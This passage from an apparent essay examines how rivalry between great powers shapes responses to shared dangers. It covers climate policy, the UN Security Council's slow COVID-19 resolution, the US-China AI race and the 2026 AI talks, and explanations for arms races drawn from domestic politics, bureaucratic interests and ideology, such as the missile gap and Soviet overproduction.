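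Trump's second administration reversed the argument, treating climate policy as the threat (E&E News, *White House says the real threat is climate policy*). The White House's *2025 National Security Strategy* mentions climate change only in a sentence that rejects "climate change" and "Net Zero" as ideologies that harm Europe, threaten the United States and "subsidize our adversaries". The document doesn't explain the subsidy, but China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries, so a country that gives up fossil fuels is likely to buy from it. The strategy calls for "energy dominance" in oil, gas, coal and nuclear power, partly to limit adversaries' influence and to keep America's lead in AI.

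The Pentagon's 2022 National Defense Strategy listed climate change and pandemics among the threats to American security, according to the United States Studies Centre's *What is in Trump's new National Defense Strategy*. The 2026 strategy leaves out climate, according to *The 2026 National Defense Strategy by the Numbers*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

| US strategy documents | Climate change | China |
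|---|---|---|
| National security and defence strategies, 2022 | A security threat, perhaps an existential one | The main strategic competitor |
| National Security Strategy, 2025 | Climate policy is the threat | An economic near-equal to outcompete and deter |
| National Defense Strategy, 2026 | No mention | A power to deter, in less confrontational language |

The documents in the table that emphasize China most also tend to discuss climate change more, which suggests that fear of China didn't push climate change off the agenda. A few documents from two administrations can't settle the question, but the parties' long disagreement over climate is a simpler explanation for the change. Still, with the phrase "subsidize our adversaries," officials cited rivals as a reason to reject action on a shared danger, even if they would have rejected it anyway.

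Expectations of cooperation have fallen too. In an Atlantic Council survey of nearly 450 geopolitical experts, fewer than 20 percent expected climate change to be the main driver of global political cooperation over the next decade, down from half two years earlier (McDonnell, 2026, *Fewer experts see climate change as global security threat, survey finds*). Yet 80 percent expected the world to get hotter, so most still believed in the hazard.

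### Whether security arguments win public support

Advocates of climate policy have often hoped that a national security argument would persuade people who are not moved by environmental arguments. Singh and Swanson (2017) tested this in *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*. They recruited Americans in March 2015 through MTurk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Of 1,104 participants, 1,053 gave usable answers.

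Six groups of about 150 people each read a paragraph on climate change as a matter of national security, human rights or environmental science, with or without its official source. The security paragraph was the Defense Department's promise to adapt. A control group read nothing. Participants then rated the importance of climate policy from 0 to 10 and ranked it against five other global issues, including terrorism and the spread of nuclear weapons.

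The control group's average rating was 7.14, and no paragraph raised it by a statistically significant amount. Naming the source seems to have backfired with Republicans, who rated climate policy about 1.5 to 2 points lower than Republicans in the control group. That estimate is rough because the groups were small and Republicans were only part of each. MTurk participants also don't represent the country, and Singh and Swanson warn that failing to find an effect does not prove there is none.

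Gainous and Merry (2022), in *Climate Change as a National Security Issue*, thought earlier results were disappointing because researchers had lumped several arguments together. In a survey experiment on Americans' climate attitudes, they separated arguments about global instability, threats close to home, and dependence on foreign energy. The energy argument had the strongest effect, moving Republicans in a positive direction on both outcomes measured and Democrats in a negative one.

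Of the three, the energy argument is the most directly about foreign threats. CNA's officers had used it in 2007, when they warned that imported oil left the country vulnerable to "hostile regimes and terrorists". So naming a foreign danger can win over some voters whom the hazard alone does not move, though it may lose others. That could be worthwhile for a politician who needs only a few more Republican votes.

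These experiments measure how the public responds to security arguments. To test whether rivalry leads officials to make those arguments, researchers would instead have to vary how threatening a rival looked and see how officials then described climate change.

### COVID-19 at the Security Council

On 23 March 2020 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called for a worldwide ceasefire so that countries could concentrate on COVID-19. The Security Council took 100 days to endorse his call. *Security Council Resolution on COVID-19* (2020), published by Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council, describes the delay step by step.

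The first dispute was over the name and origin of the virus. According to Pavone, in *Security Council Resolution 2532 (2020) on COVID-19*, the United States wanted the text to refer to the "Wuhan virus", while China wanted no criticism of its early response. In April France got both to accept "COVID-19". On 14 April Trump halted American funding for the WHO, which he later called "China-centric", a charge the WHO denied. The United States then refused to let the resolution mention the WHO, while China insisted that it be mentioned. In May the United States rejected even a vague reference to "specialized health agencies".

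In the eventual compromise, the Council referred to the WHO only indirectly, by noting that it had considered an earlier General Assembly resolution that acknowledged the WHO's role. All fifteen members voted for the text on 1 July.

Rivalry caused only part of the delay. South Africa wanted language on easing sanctions, and Russia and the United States wanted to exempt operations against terrorist groups. But the quarrel over the WHO held up the text through most of May and June, after negotiators had settled the counterterrorism question. This is unusually direct evidence that a great-power dispute blocked agreement on a danger both powers faced.

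The harm is harder to establish. The International Crisis Group's *Salvaging the Security Council's Coronavirus Response* (2020) describes the ceasefire appeal as having "fallen flat" by August. Pavone blames the delay and the resolution's non-binding form, but warring parties often ignore the Council, so an earlier resolution might also have failed. The resolution also dealt with wars rather than tests or vaccines, and the General Assembly had already passed two resolutions on cooperation against the virus.

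The argument about COVID-19's origins may have done more damage to preparations for the next pandemic. In 2025 the WHO's expert group on the virus's origins said China had still not provided early genetic sequences and laboratory records that the group had requested. Without them, it is hard to know whether safer laboratories or a stricter wildlife trade would have prevented the pandemic. American accusations gave Beijing a reason to withhold such records, but the secrecy began earlier. At the beginning of January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded the doctor Li Wenliang for warning colleagues, three weeks before Trump publicly thanked China for its "transparency".

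### When fear for the nation paid for health

Framing these threats as national ones has also brought in a lot of money. In 2005, with bird flu spreading in Asia, George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for a pandemic, and in December Congress approved about half of that. Singh and Swanson cite research by Adam Kamradt-Scott and Colin McInnes, who found that presenting influenza as a security threat increased political attention and helped change policy. In 2020 the US health and defence departments jointly ran Operation Warp Speed, which spent more than $10 billion on COVID-19 vaccines. The US government gave Americans priority, but people elsewhere eventually benefited from the same vaccines.

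It is hard to say how much of this money was due to the framing, since a disease that is killing voters gets attention whatever officials call it. The 2014 Ebola outbreak is a better example of the framing's effect, because very few Americans caught the disease. The Obama administration worked with China on a UN Security Council resolution that declared the outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and security. Pavone credits the Council with helping to coordinate the response and attract funds, and Congress approved $5.4 billion that December.

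The 2014 resolution identified Ebola as the threat, whereas American officials wanted the 2020 text to blame China as well. The contrast fits the narrower claim that problems arise when a state treats its rival, rather than the hazard, as the threat. But the comparison isn't controlled, because the United States and China had better relations in 2014 and neither could blame the other for Ebola.

### The pandemic agreement without the United States

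The United States left the WHO on 22 January 2026. In a fact sheet, *US Withdrawal from the World Health Organization*, the US health department cited the WHO's handling of a pandemic "originating in Wuhan, China", its failure to reform and its lack of independence. The department also complained of the cost, which had averaged about $680 million a year, mostly in voluntary contributions.

Leaving the World Health Organization may have made Americans less safe. Associated Press' *US completes withdrawal from World Health Organization* (2026) reports that officials had not worked out how to replace lost access to other countries' data, which could give early warning of an outbreak. The department says it will work with partners directly. That might replace some of the data, but probably not data from countries whose governments distrust Washington, and an outbreak could easily begin in one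 of those countries.

The remaining WHO members adopted a legally binding pandemic agreement in May 2025, but they cannot put it into effect until they finish an annex on sharing dangerous pathogens and the products that companies develop from them. They missed their May 2026 deadline. In November they recommitted to finishing by May 2027, according to the WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

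The dispute over the annex is about sharing pathogens and the benefits that come from them, and has little to do with China and the United States. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that African countries want access and benefit-sharing to be "on an equal footing". Under their proposal, countries or regions would keep control of samples and data, and a manufacturer would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO before using them. Indonesia acted on the same grievance in 2007, when it stopped sending bird flu samples abroad because foreign companies could turn them into vaccines that Indonesians could not afford.

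On 12 October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a declaration on pandemic preparedness by 153 votes to 3, with Argentina, Israel and the United States voting against. Cullinan reports in *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness* (2026) that the United States objected over sexual and reproductive health, repeated references to "equity", and agreements it had not joined. Iran, which is not an American ally, shared the objection over sexual and reproductive health.

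## Artificial intelligence as a shared danger and as a race

Climate change gives a government little advantage over a rival, but AI could give it a great deal. Officials who fear AI therefore also have reasons to want more of it, as their predecessors did with the hydrogen bomb. In 2023 Sears listed AI among the cases in which the great powers had reached no consensus. The outcome is still undecided, so the case can show how the framings of AI as a shared danger and as a race compete, but not which one will prevail.

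### From extinction warnings to "winning the race"

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American charity, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research charity, issued a one-sentence statement saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. That November, at Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries including China and the United States accepted that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They promised to cooperate but did not commit to halting development.

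The race framing is older than these warnings. China announced in 2017 that it aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030, and the United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. Some people used both framings. Two months after signing the extinction statement, Amodei told senators that a pause in American development would only hand power to adversaries "who do not share our values", as *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts. Even Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI safety drew its authority to make developers report their safety tests from a Korean War law for mobilizing industry.

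Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". In February his vice president, J. D. Vance, told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry. China signed the summit's statement, but Britain and the United States declined to. The administration called its AI plan that July *Winning the Race*. The plan still told officials to test leading models for national security risks and to tighten screening of orders for synthetic DNA. But by September 2026, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity.

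### Futerman's critique of Aschenbrenner

The best-known argument for the race is *Situational Awareness* (2024), a 165-page essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee. He expected AI to automate AI research within a few years and produce superintelligence soon afterwards. He thought whoever had it first would gain a decisive military advantage, so he wanted the United States to win.

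In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Gideon Futerman, a co-author of *The Manhattan Trap*, applied Sears's two framings to Aschenbrenner's essay. He counted 31 uses of "national security" and 6 of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly meant AI's danger to humanity, while three described a race with China. These counts are suggestive at best, because Aschenbrenner also spends a chapter on keeping superintelligent AI under control, and a writer can discuss that danger without using "humanity" or "existential". The scenario that Aschenbrenner says worries him most is better evidence. In it, China or another adversary steals a model just before it can improve itself rapidly.

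Futerman mainly objects that such writing helps to create the race it describes. He also argues that Aschenbrenner's own assumptions make racing dangerous. If superintelligence could defeat even a nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival that believed this would have a reason to attack before the superintelligence was finished. And if building it required a vast government project, governments could avoid the danger simply by not starting one. The second argument is weaker now that private companies have paid for enormous data centres themselves.

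Readers replied that Futerman had treated the race as a choice between stories when incentives might be driving it. Aschenbrenner had himself argued that any government alarmed enough to want a treaty would also see that falling a few months behind could put it at a permanent disadvantage. Each side would be tempted to break out of the treaty and would expect the other to do the same. Futerman conceded that this was the strongest objection to a treaty but denied that it justified the national framing, because governments could still regulate AI in ordinary ways without treating it as a question of survival.

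Incentives and stories are hard to separate in AI races because, in some formal models, a government's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, and an influential essay can change those expectations. Futerman's argument is most persuasive where governments are still unsure whether their rivals will race, and least persuasive where each is certain that the other will.

### What companies do with the race argument

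In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, focuses more on how people use the idea of an AI race than on whether the race is real. He describes a "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead of its rival. His American evidence includes companies' March 2025 advice to the government on its AI plan. OpenAI warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030" and said that state laws might weaken national security. Google called for federal law to override state laws on the most advanced models. Anthropic supported strengthening "America's dominance" and wanted fewer barriers to rapid deployment, though it also proposed that federal agencies be able to assess any powerful AI system quickly.

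The people leading AI work at all three companies had signed the extinction statement less than two years earlier. They may have feared AI and still preferred that China not build it first. But the race argument also supported requests that would save the companies money, so it is poor evidence of what they feared.

Abiri tests the sacrifice by its own standard, national security, and finds that it depends on three doubtful assumptions:

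- Extra speed brings a lasting lead. In fact the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from nine to two percent in the thirteen months to February 2025.
- Rules slow companies down a great deal. Abiri replies that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and attract investment.
- A lead gained without safeguards makes the country safer. He expects it to leave the country more exposed to cyberattacks, then to biological weapons, and eventually to AI that nobody can control.

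The shrinking gap is his best evidence, but it can support either side. A lead of only a few months is a poor reason to take large risks, but an official who sees a rival close behind may conclude the country has to go faster.

Abiri's quotations show that people made the race argument, but they don't show that it changed policy. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters said the country needed the ban to beat China, but the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. Trump pursued much the same aim by executive order that December, so the argument seems to have persuaded the White House more than Congress.

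### What China says and does

Chinese officials describe AI as a danger to all humanity more readily than Trump's officials do. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, announced in October 2023, called for AI to remain under human control, and Xi Jinping repeated the point in Washington in September 2026. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's senior leadership, to prepare for "unprecedented risks and challenges". At the same meeting he also called AI a strategic technology and told officials to master advanced chips and basic software. In 2018 he had spoken of occupying "the high ground" in core AI technologies.

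China's conduct is also mixed. It regulated chatbots earlier than the United States, and developers have to register their algorithms and pass security assessments. But when it completed its rules for generative AI in July 2023, it dropped a draft requirement for blanket licensing. Abiri sees this as a milder Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice, although he admits that outsiders have to infer Beijing's motives because it deliberates in secret. The final rules also require AI to uphold "core socialist values", so some of them protect the party more than humanity.

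The gap between words and conduct was clearer in September 2024, when about sixty governments, including the United States, endorsed a non-binding blueprint for the responsible use of military AI at a conference in Seoul. China attended but did not endorse it. Chinese diplomats had earlier accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony. Chinese officials often pair warnings of shared danger with a demand that Washington stop holding China back. American officials can dismiss such warnings as a bid to catch up, much as Molotov dismissed the Baruch Plan as a way to preserve the American nuclear monopoly.

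### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to begin a new round of talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026) reports that former American officials defended the talks as a way to learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. They justified discussing a shared danger by its benefit to the United States, an argument that is probably useful in Washington.

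During Xi's visit in September, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had adopted Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". But the Chinese statement, cited in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), calls the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the next round is set for November.

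On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. The new rules also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. After the meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that humans must take part in military decisions involving AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as insisting that this had "nothing to do with competition". In the same interview, he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

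The agreement goes further than the 2024 promise about nuclear weapons, but its scope is uncertain. Bessent spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of a "major military operation", which would leave out many decisions. He described no way to check compliance, and a promise about how armies use AI does not limit the power of the AI systems that companies build.

These agreements are evidence that rivals can discuss a common danger while competing over it, but they require little sacrifice. An incident channel works a little like the hotline that Moscow and Washington set up in 1963, which helped in a crisis and required neither side to give up a weapon. Restraint in developing AI would be a much greater sacrifice, and neither government has offered it to the other.

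### Different meanings of safety

Distrust may not be the only obstacle to a larger agreement. Guo and Zhang (2026) argue in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* that China, the European Union and the United States are regulating different things under the same name. They collected official policy texts from 2023 to 2025 and measured which terms appeared within 15-word windows of each other more often than chance would predict. On their scale, 0 means no more often than chance and 1 means always together.

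In the European texts, "safety" was most closely tied to "health" (0.52), as one might expect in rules for a dangerous product. In the American texts, it was most closely tied to "robustness" (0.38), which suggests an engineering problem. The Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was closest to "stability" (0.24). Guo and Zhang conclude that governments could sincerely want to coordinate on AI safety and still fail, because each means something different by it.

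The American result is very weak. "Robustness" appears in only 15 of the overlapping windows, as many as a single use of the word would produce. The European finding has much stronger support, since "health" appears in 975 windows. The one American text that Guo and Zhang name is Biden's order, which Trump had already revoked, so their results offer little evidence about the race language that followed. Different meanings also do not always prevent agreement. In the September talks, the two governments created one dialogue under two names. Such differences would matter more in a treaty that had to define which AI systems were unsafe.

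### What citizens want

Citizens in the two leading AI powers are less supportive of international rules than people elsewhere. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025. Each respondent saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war, and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write the rules, and whether the rules would be national or international. The table gives the statistically significant preferences.

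| Country | Aim | Who writes the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | Safety | Firms, slightly | International |
| China | No clear preference | Government | National |
| Germany | Safety | Government | International |
| India | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| United Kingdom | Safety | Government | International |
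| United States | Safety | Government | No clear preference |

Across all seven countries, respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal aimed at safety than one aimed at innovation. Their preference for international rules was about a quarter as large. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but the difference could have been due to chance. They favoured national rules especially strongly for AI in war.

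Lundgren and Tallberg compare the pattern with earlier research on trade, in which people's views reflected their country's competitive position. That fits the claim about rivalry, but the survey questions did not include a rival. Americans and Chinese might instead think that a country with its own large AI companies can regulate them at home. An experiment that varied the name of the partner, as Yeung and Quek's did for trade, would help separate these explanations.

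Americans' preference for safety was among the strongest in the survey, even though their government was promoting innovation and speed at the time. Across all the countries surveyed, people with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs favoured safety by about 8 points less than people with none of these. Officials and their advisers are more likely to come from the first group.

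### The case for national security tools

Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, which issued the extinction statement. In March 2025 he published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that national security tools could reduce the danger. Its central idea is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, which is modelled on nuclear deterrence. If a state seems close to building AI that would let it dominate the others, or that might escape its control, its rivals sabotage the project. They would begin with spying and covert cyberattacks, and could eventually bomb data centres. The expectation of sabotage is meant to deter every government from trying to win outright.

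Besides deterrence, Hendrycks and his co-authors want great powers to keep advanced chips and the weights of dangerous models away from terrorists, much as they guard fissile material, and to strengthen their own economies and armed forces, partly by making more chips at home. They reject a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence, because China would notice it and respond.

Sabotage is the strongest challenge to the view that a national framing always makes a shared danger worse. A government could sabotage a rival's reckless project without any concern for humanity, and everyone might still be safer as a result. In the racers' game described by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, racing alone is worth 4 and mutual restraint is worth 3. If successful sabotage cut the value of racing alone to 1, it would need to succeed just over a third of the time to make restraint the better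 choice against a rival that also holds back.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weakest on timing. Nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation for an attack that everybody can see, while this version requires a government to attack first, based on a judgement about what a rival's computers might soon produce. Satellites can find a large data centre but cannot show what is being trained there, and a breakthrough in software might need no new buildings. A government could therefore wait until it was too late to intervene, or act too early and start a war over a harmless project. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose clearer rules of escalation and building data centres far from cities, which would limit the damage from a mistake but not make one much less likely.

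Even so, their proposal treats an uncontrolled AI project as a threat no matter who runs it, which puts the focus more on the hazard than on China. But each government would probably watch its rival's projects more suspiciously than its own.

### The companies' proposals to slow down

The framing of AI as a danger to all humanity had not disappeared by late 2026. On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making AI behave as its developers intend). He said that no incident had prompted the decision. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse, and promised to wait 14 days before using each new model for research into more capable AI.

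The same day, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman proposed that laboratories agree to limit how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise those limits only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

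Twenty months earlier, these leaders' companies had urged Washington to beat China. Their proposals show that organizations that use the race argument can still present AI as a danger to all humanity. Anthropic's delay is better evidence of this, because the company gives something up whether or not anyone else follows. The sacrifice may be modest, however, since smaller-scale research continued. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the delay in training would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

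Sears's theory concerns the consent of governments, and neither company is a great power. These proposals show that influential people are still asking for restraint, not that Beijing or Washington has agreed to it. The companies also have their own reasons to prefer common limits, under which none of them would have to slow down while its competitors continued.

OpenAI's plan already faces the familiar problem of verification. The company suggested measuring progress by how well a model predicts text. On 4 December, Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published his company's figures on that measure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and that laboratories could easily game it. Unlike the consultants of 1946, who could at least count uranium mines, the two companies have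 not yet agreed on what to measure.

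## Domestic politics, bureaucratic interests and ideology as rival explanations

Governments usually justify their weapons by pointing to a rival, and would do so even if they had built the weapons to win votes or keep a laboratory open. Much of the evidence that rivalry drives policy comes from what officials said and wrote, so it cannot by itself rule out explanations in which the rival matters less.

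In *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?*, Sagan (1996) compared three explanations. In his security model, a state builds the bomb because a rival has it or soon will, and its own bomb then threatens another state. In his domestic politics model, the bomb serves politicians, laboratories or armed services at home. In his norms model, leaders build or renounce the bomb because they think doing so gives their country standing.

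The comparison below splits Sagan's domestic politics model in two, because politicians and bureaucracies want different things. It also adds ideology, which resembles his norms model but concerns how leaders see the enemy rather than how they see their own country.

| Explanation | Why leaders treat a shared danger as a national matter | Prediction that differs from the security dilemma's |
|---|---|---|
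| Domestic politics | Toughness toward the rival wins votes or holds a coalition together | The framing changes with the government, even if the rival stays the same |
| Bureaucratic interest | Agencies and manufacturers need a threat to justify their budgets | Programmes outlive the threat that justified them |
| Ideology | Leaders think the rival's political system makes it hostile | Reassurance does not reduce distrust |

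Sagan thinks the evidence for the security model is often weaker than it looks. Leaders have an interest in saying they acted for the nation's safety. Scholars tend to start with a decision and work backwards to the threat that "must" have caused it, and they usually find one because most states have some threat nearby.

### Elections and the missile gap

Even if a rival country has done nothing new, an opposition politician can accuse the government of letting it get ahead. The government may be unable to answer without revealing secrets, so it either adopts a tougher line or risks losing office to someone who has.

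The American "missile gap" is the best-known example. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and weeks later it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Many Americans came to believe the Soviet Union was building a large lead in ICBMs. John F. Kennedy made this an issue in the 1960 presidential election, which he won by about 0.2 percentage points. RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021) argues that the false alarm set patterns that lasted throughout the arms race.

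The CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970), an internal review, traces how far the secret estimates fell.

| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM strength |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | Could reach 500 missiles between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | Probably 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time |

Analysts later reduced even the last figure, and historians usually put the true number at about four. The public argument exaggerated the problem further because people compared planned American forces with projected Soviet ones, as the CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* explains.

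Electoral politics explains why the gap became a campaign issue, but not why the secret estimates were wrong. In a briefing note of February 1961, Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, wrote that analysts would have preferred to give no numbers. They provided them anyway because the missile was too important to ignore, and they reasoned that a lack of firm evidence for Soviet deployment did not rule it out. The security dilemma would predict this, since Soviet secrecy left American officials to plan against what might be there. But British analysts, who had much the same intelligence, came closer to the truth about ICBMs, so the American analysts' assumptions mattered too.

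Kennedy may have believed in the missile gap. Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, notes that definitive proof that there was no gap came only from a satellite mission in late 1961, and suggests comparing Kennedy's speeches before and after his intelligence briefing during the campaign. If he kept making the charge after learning how doubtful it was, that would support the domestic explanation. In February 1961 Robert McNamara, his new Secretary of Defense, told reporters that he saw no sign of a gap, and Kennedy then said it was too early to judge. American climate policy was reversed between Biden and Trump even though China was the main rival under both, which is clearer evidence that a change of government can change the framing.

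India was not a great power in the sense used here, but it is Sagan's best example of domestic politics as an explanation. China, which had defeated India in a border war in 1962, tested a nuclear weapon in 1964. A government that put security first would probably have started a crash programme or sought protection from a nuclear ally. India did neither consistently. American intelligence thought India could test a device by 1967 or 1968, but India waited until May 1974.

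By then Prime Minister Indira Gandhi was unpopular and facing a railway strike. She made the decision with a few advisers and nuclear scientists. Nobody asked the armed services how nuclear weapons would affect their plans, and the defence minister reportedly learned of the final decision only ten days before the test. Public support for Gandhi rose by a third in the month after the test. Sagan admits that her motives remain unknown. A defender of the security model could also point out that the United States had sent an aircraft carrier toward India during its 1971 war with Pakistan. But if the test was meant to help build a deterrent, it is odd that the military was excluded from the planning.

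### Armed services and missile designers

Weapons programmes can also start with the organizations that would build or use the weapons. Sagan calls such programmes "solutions looking for a problem". In the process he describes, scientists at a state laboratory propose a weapon because the work is exciting and brings in money. They find a military sponsor whose role the weapon would enlarge, and together they win over politicians, partly by encouraging "extreme perceptions of foreign threats".

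Competition among the American armed services over nuclear roles shows that a bureaucracy can use an argument on humanity's behalf as readily as a foreign threat to advance its interests. In 1949 the government cancelled the navy's new aircraft carrier while continuing to buy long-range bombers for the air force. That October, the month of the scientists' report against the hydrogen bomb, Rear Admiral Ralph Ofstie told Congress that the proposed strategic bombing was militarily unsound and morally wrong. Within ten years the navy was developing Polaris, a submarine missile best suited to large targets such as cities, and its leaders were recommending a deterrent that would threaten cities. The Soviet arsenal had grown in the meantime, but the navy had also acquired a stake in the strategy it had condemned.

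The services also disagreed about the missile gap, although they shared all their evidence. The air force, which would operate the American ICBMs, often estimated more Soviet launchers than the CIA did. The army, which competed with the air force for money, often estimated fewer. Even after the estimates were corrected in 1961, the air force sometimes dissented in favor of higher numbers. But the CIA had no missiles to protect and still overestimated badly, so service interests explain the differences between the estimates better than they explain the shared error.

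In the Soviet Union, manufacturers seem to have had even more influence. *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines 1995) draws on interviews with retired Soviet officers and officials, who described a defence industry that delivered more missiles than the armed forces had ordered. One missile specialist said studies in 1979 found that the number in storage was ten times what alert duty required. Competing design bureaus each got their missiles into production, and at times the country had up to 12 types of ICBM in service. When a factory director asked Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister, to take a few dozen more missiles, Ustinov asked what he would do with them. The director replied, "how will we feed the workers?", and Ustinov took them.

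Soviet leaders also kept buying weapons after their own analysts had undermined the case for them. In the early 1970s, military modellers calculated that using 2 percent of the nuclear weapons available for a European war would halt all operations for two days. The General Staff accepted the findings, but the Communist Party's Central Committee rejected them and ordered the modernization of those forces to continue.

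The officers who gave such accounts had reason to blame industry for the waste. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) reports that Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who sponsored the research, was not entirely persuaded that industrialists had determined the size of the arsenal. However, the story about the factory director came from Vitalii Kataev, who had worked in the Central Committee's defence industry department and had less reason to take the army's side.

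Matthew Evangelista's comparison of the United States and the Soviet Union suggests that rivalry and bureaucracy played different parts in each. In *Issue-area and foreign policy revisited* (1989), he attributes the contrast in how they developed weapons to their domestic structures. In the United States, scientists and engineers promoted new ideas from the bottom up, while Soviet leaders organized a response from the top down. One of his examples is battlefield nuclear weapons. In 1947–48, the syllabus of a US Army staff college course on atomic weapons gave no sign that they might be used to support ground troops. By early 1951, Oppenheimer and Major General James Gavin had each published articles on this use, and the Korean War had made their arguments more urgent.

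According to *How technology fuels the arms race*, secrecy and central control slowed Soviet inventors but allowed the state to mass-produce its responses to American technology. Evangelista's *Innovation and the Arms Race* finds that the United States usually introduced new military technology and the Soviet Union typically reacted. Hines's interviews fit this pattern, but they indicate that American competition mostly drove the quality of Soviet weapons, and that the number built depended mostly on the needs of Soviet industry.

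The bureaucratic explanation predicts that programmes will outlive the threats that justified them, and the record is mixed. After September 1961 American officials could no longer cite a Soviet lead in ICBMs, but the United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The political scientist Desmond Ball later argued that this number owed more to bargaining with the air force and Congress than to a calculation of need. But the Soviet Union could build more ICBMs, and soon did. After the Cold War, both countries made deep cuts in their arsenals despite the interests that had built them. The Soviet biological weapons programme, which expanded after Moscow signed a treaty banning such weapons, is harder to explain by an outside threat alone.

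### Ideology and distrust

Some leaders distrust a rival because of a general theory about its society. Soviet Marxists held that capitalism drove countries toward imperialism and war, and many American anticommunists held that communism committed its followers to world conquest. On either view, the rival's system makes it hostile, so a friendly act must be a trick or a sign of weakness.

Ideology can make distrust hard or even impossible to change, as Bayes' rule shows. In the earlier example, a concession four times as likely from a peaceful state as from an aggressive one raised a government's estimate that its rival was peaceful from 50 to 80 percent. A government that started at 1 percent would rise to only about 4 percent after one such concession, but to about 72 percent after four independent ones. If it instead believed that aggressive states would make such concessions just as often,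 in order to deceive, no number of them would change its estimate.

John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's Secretary of State, came close to that position. The political scientist Ole Holsti studied Dulles's public statements and found that his general opinion of the Soviet Union hardly changed when he thought it was acting less aggressively, and that he attributed the improvement to Soviet weakness. When Moscow announced in 1956 that it would cut its armed forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles remarked that he would rather have them on guard duty than making atomic bombs. His concern was reasonable, since the Soviet Union was coming to rely more on nuclear weapons, but he could have used the same reasoning to dismiss almost any cut in troops.

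Soviet doctrine also left little room for reassurance. According to Burr and Savranskaya, it treated the capitalist powers as inherently aggressive and confrontation with the United States as historically inevitable. Soviet leaders did not feel secure even when they had more ICBMs than the United States. However, the officials interviewed explained their fear of an American first strike partly with reasons that did not depend on Marxist ideology. American missile silos stood close together and were relatively poorly protected, so the missiles looked more useful for a first strike than for retaliation. Soviet leaders also remembered the German surprise attack of 1941.

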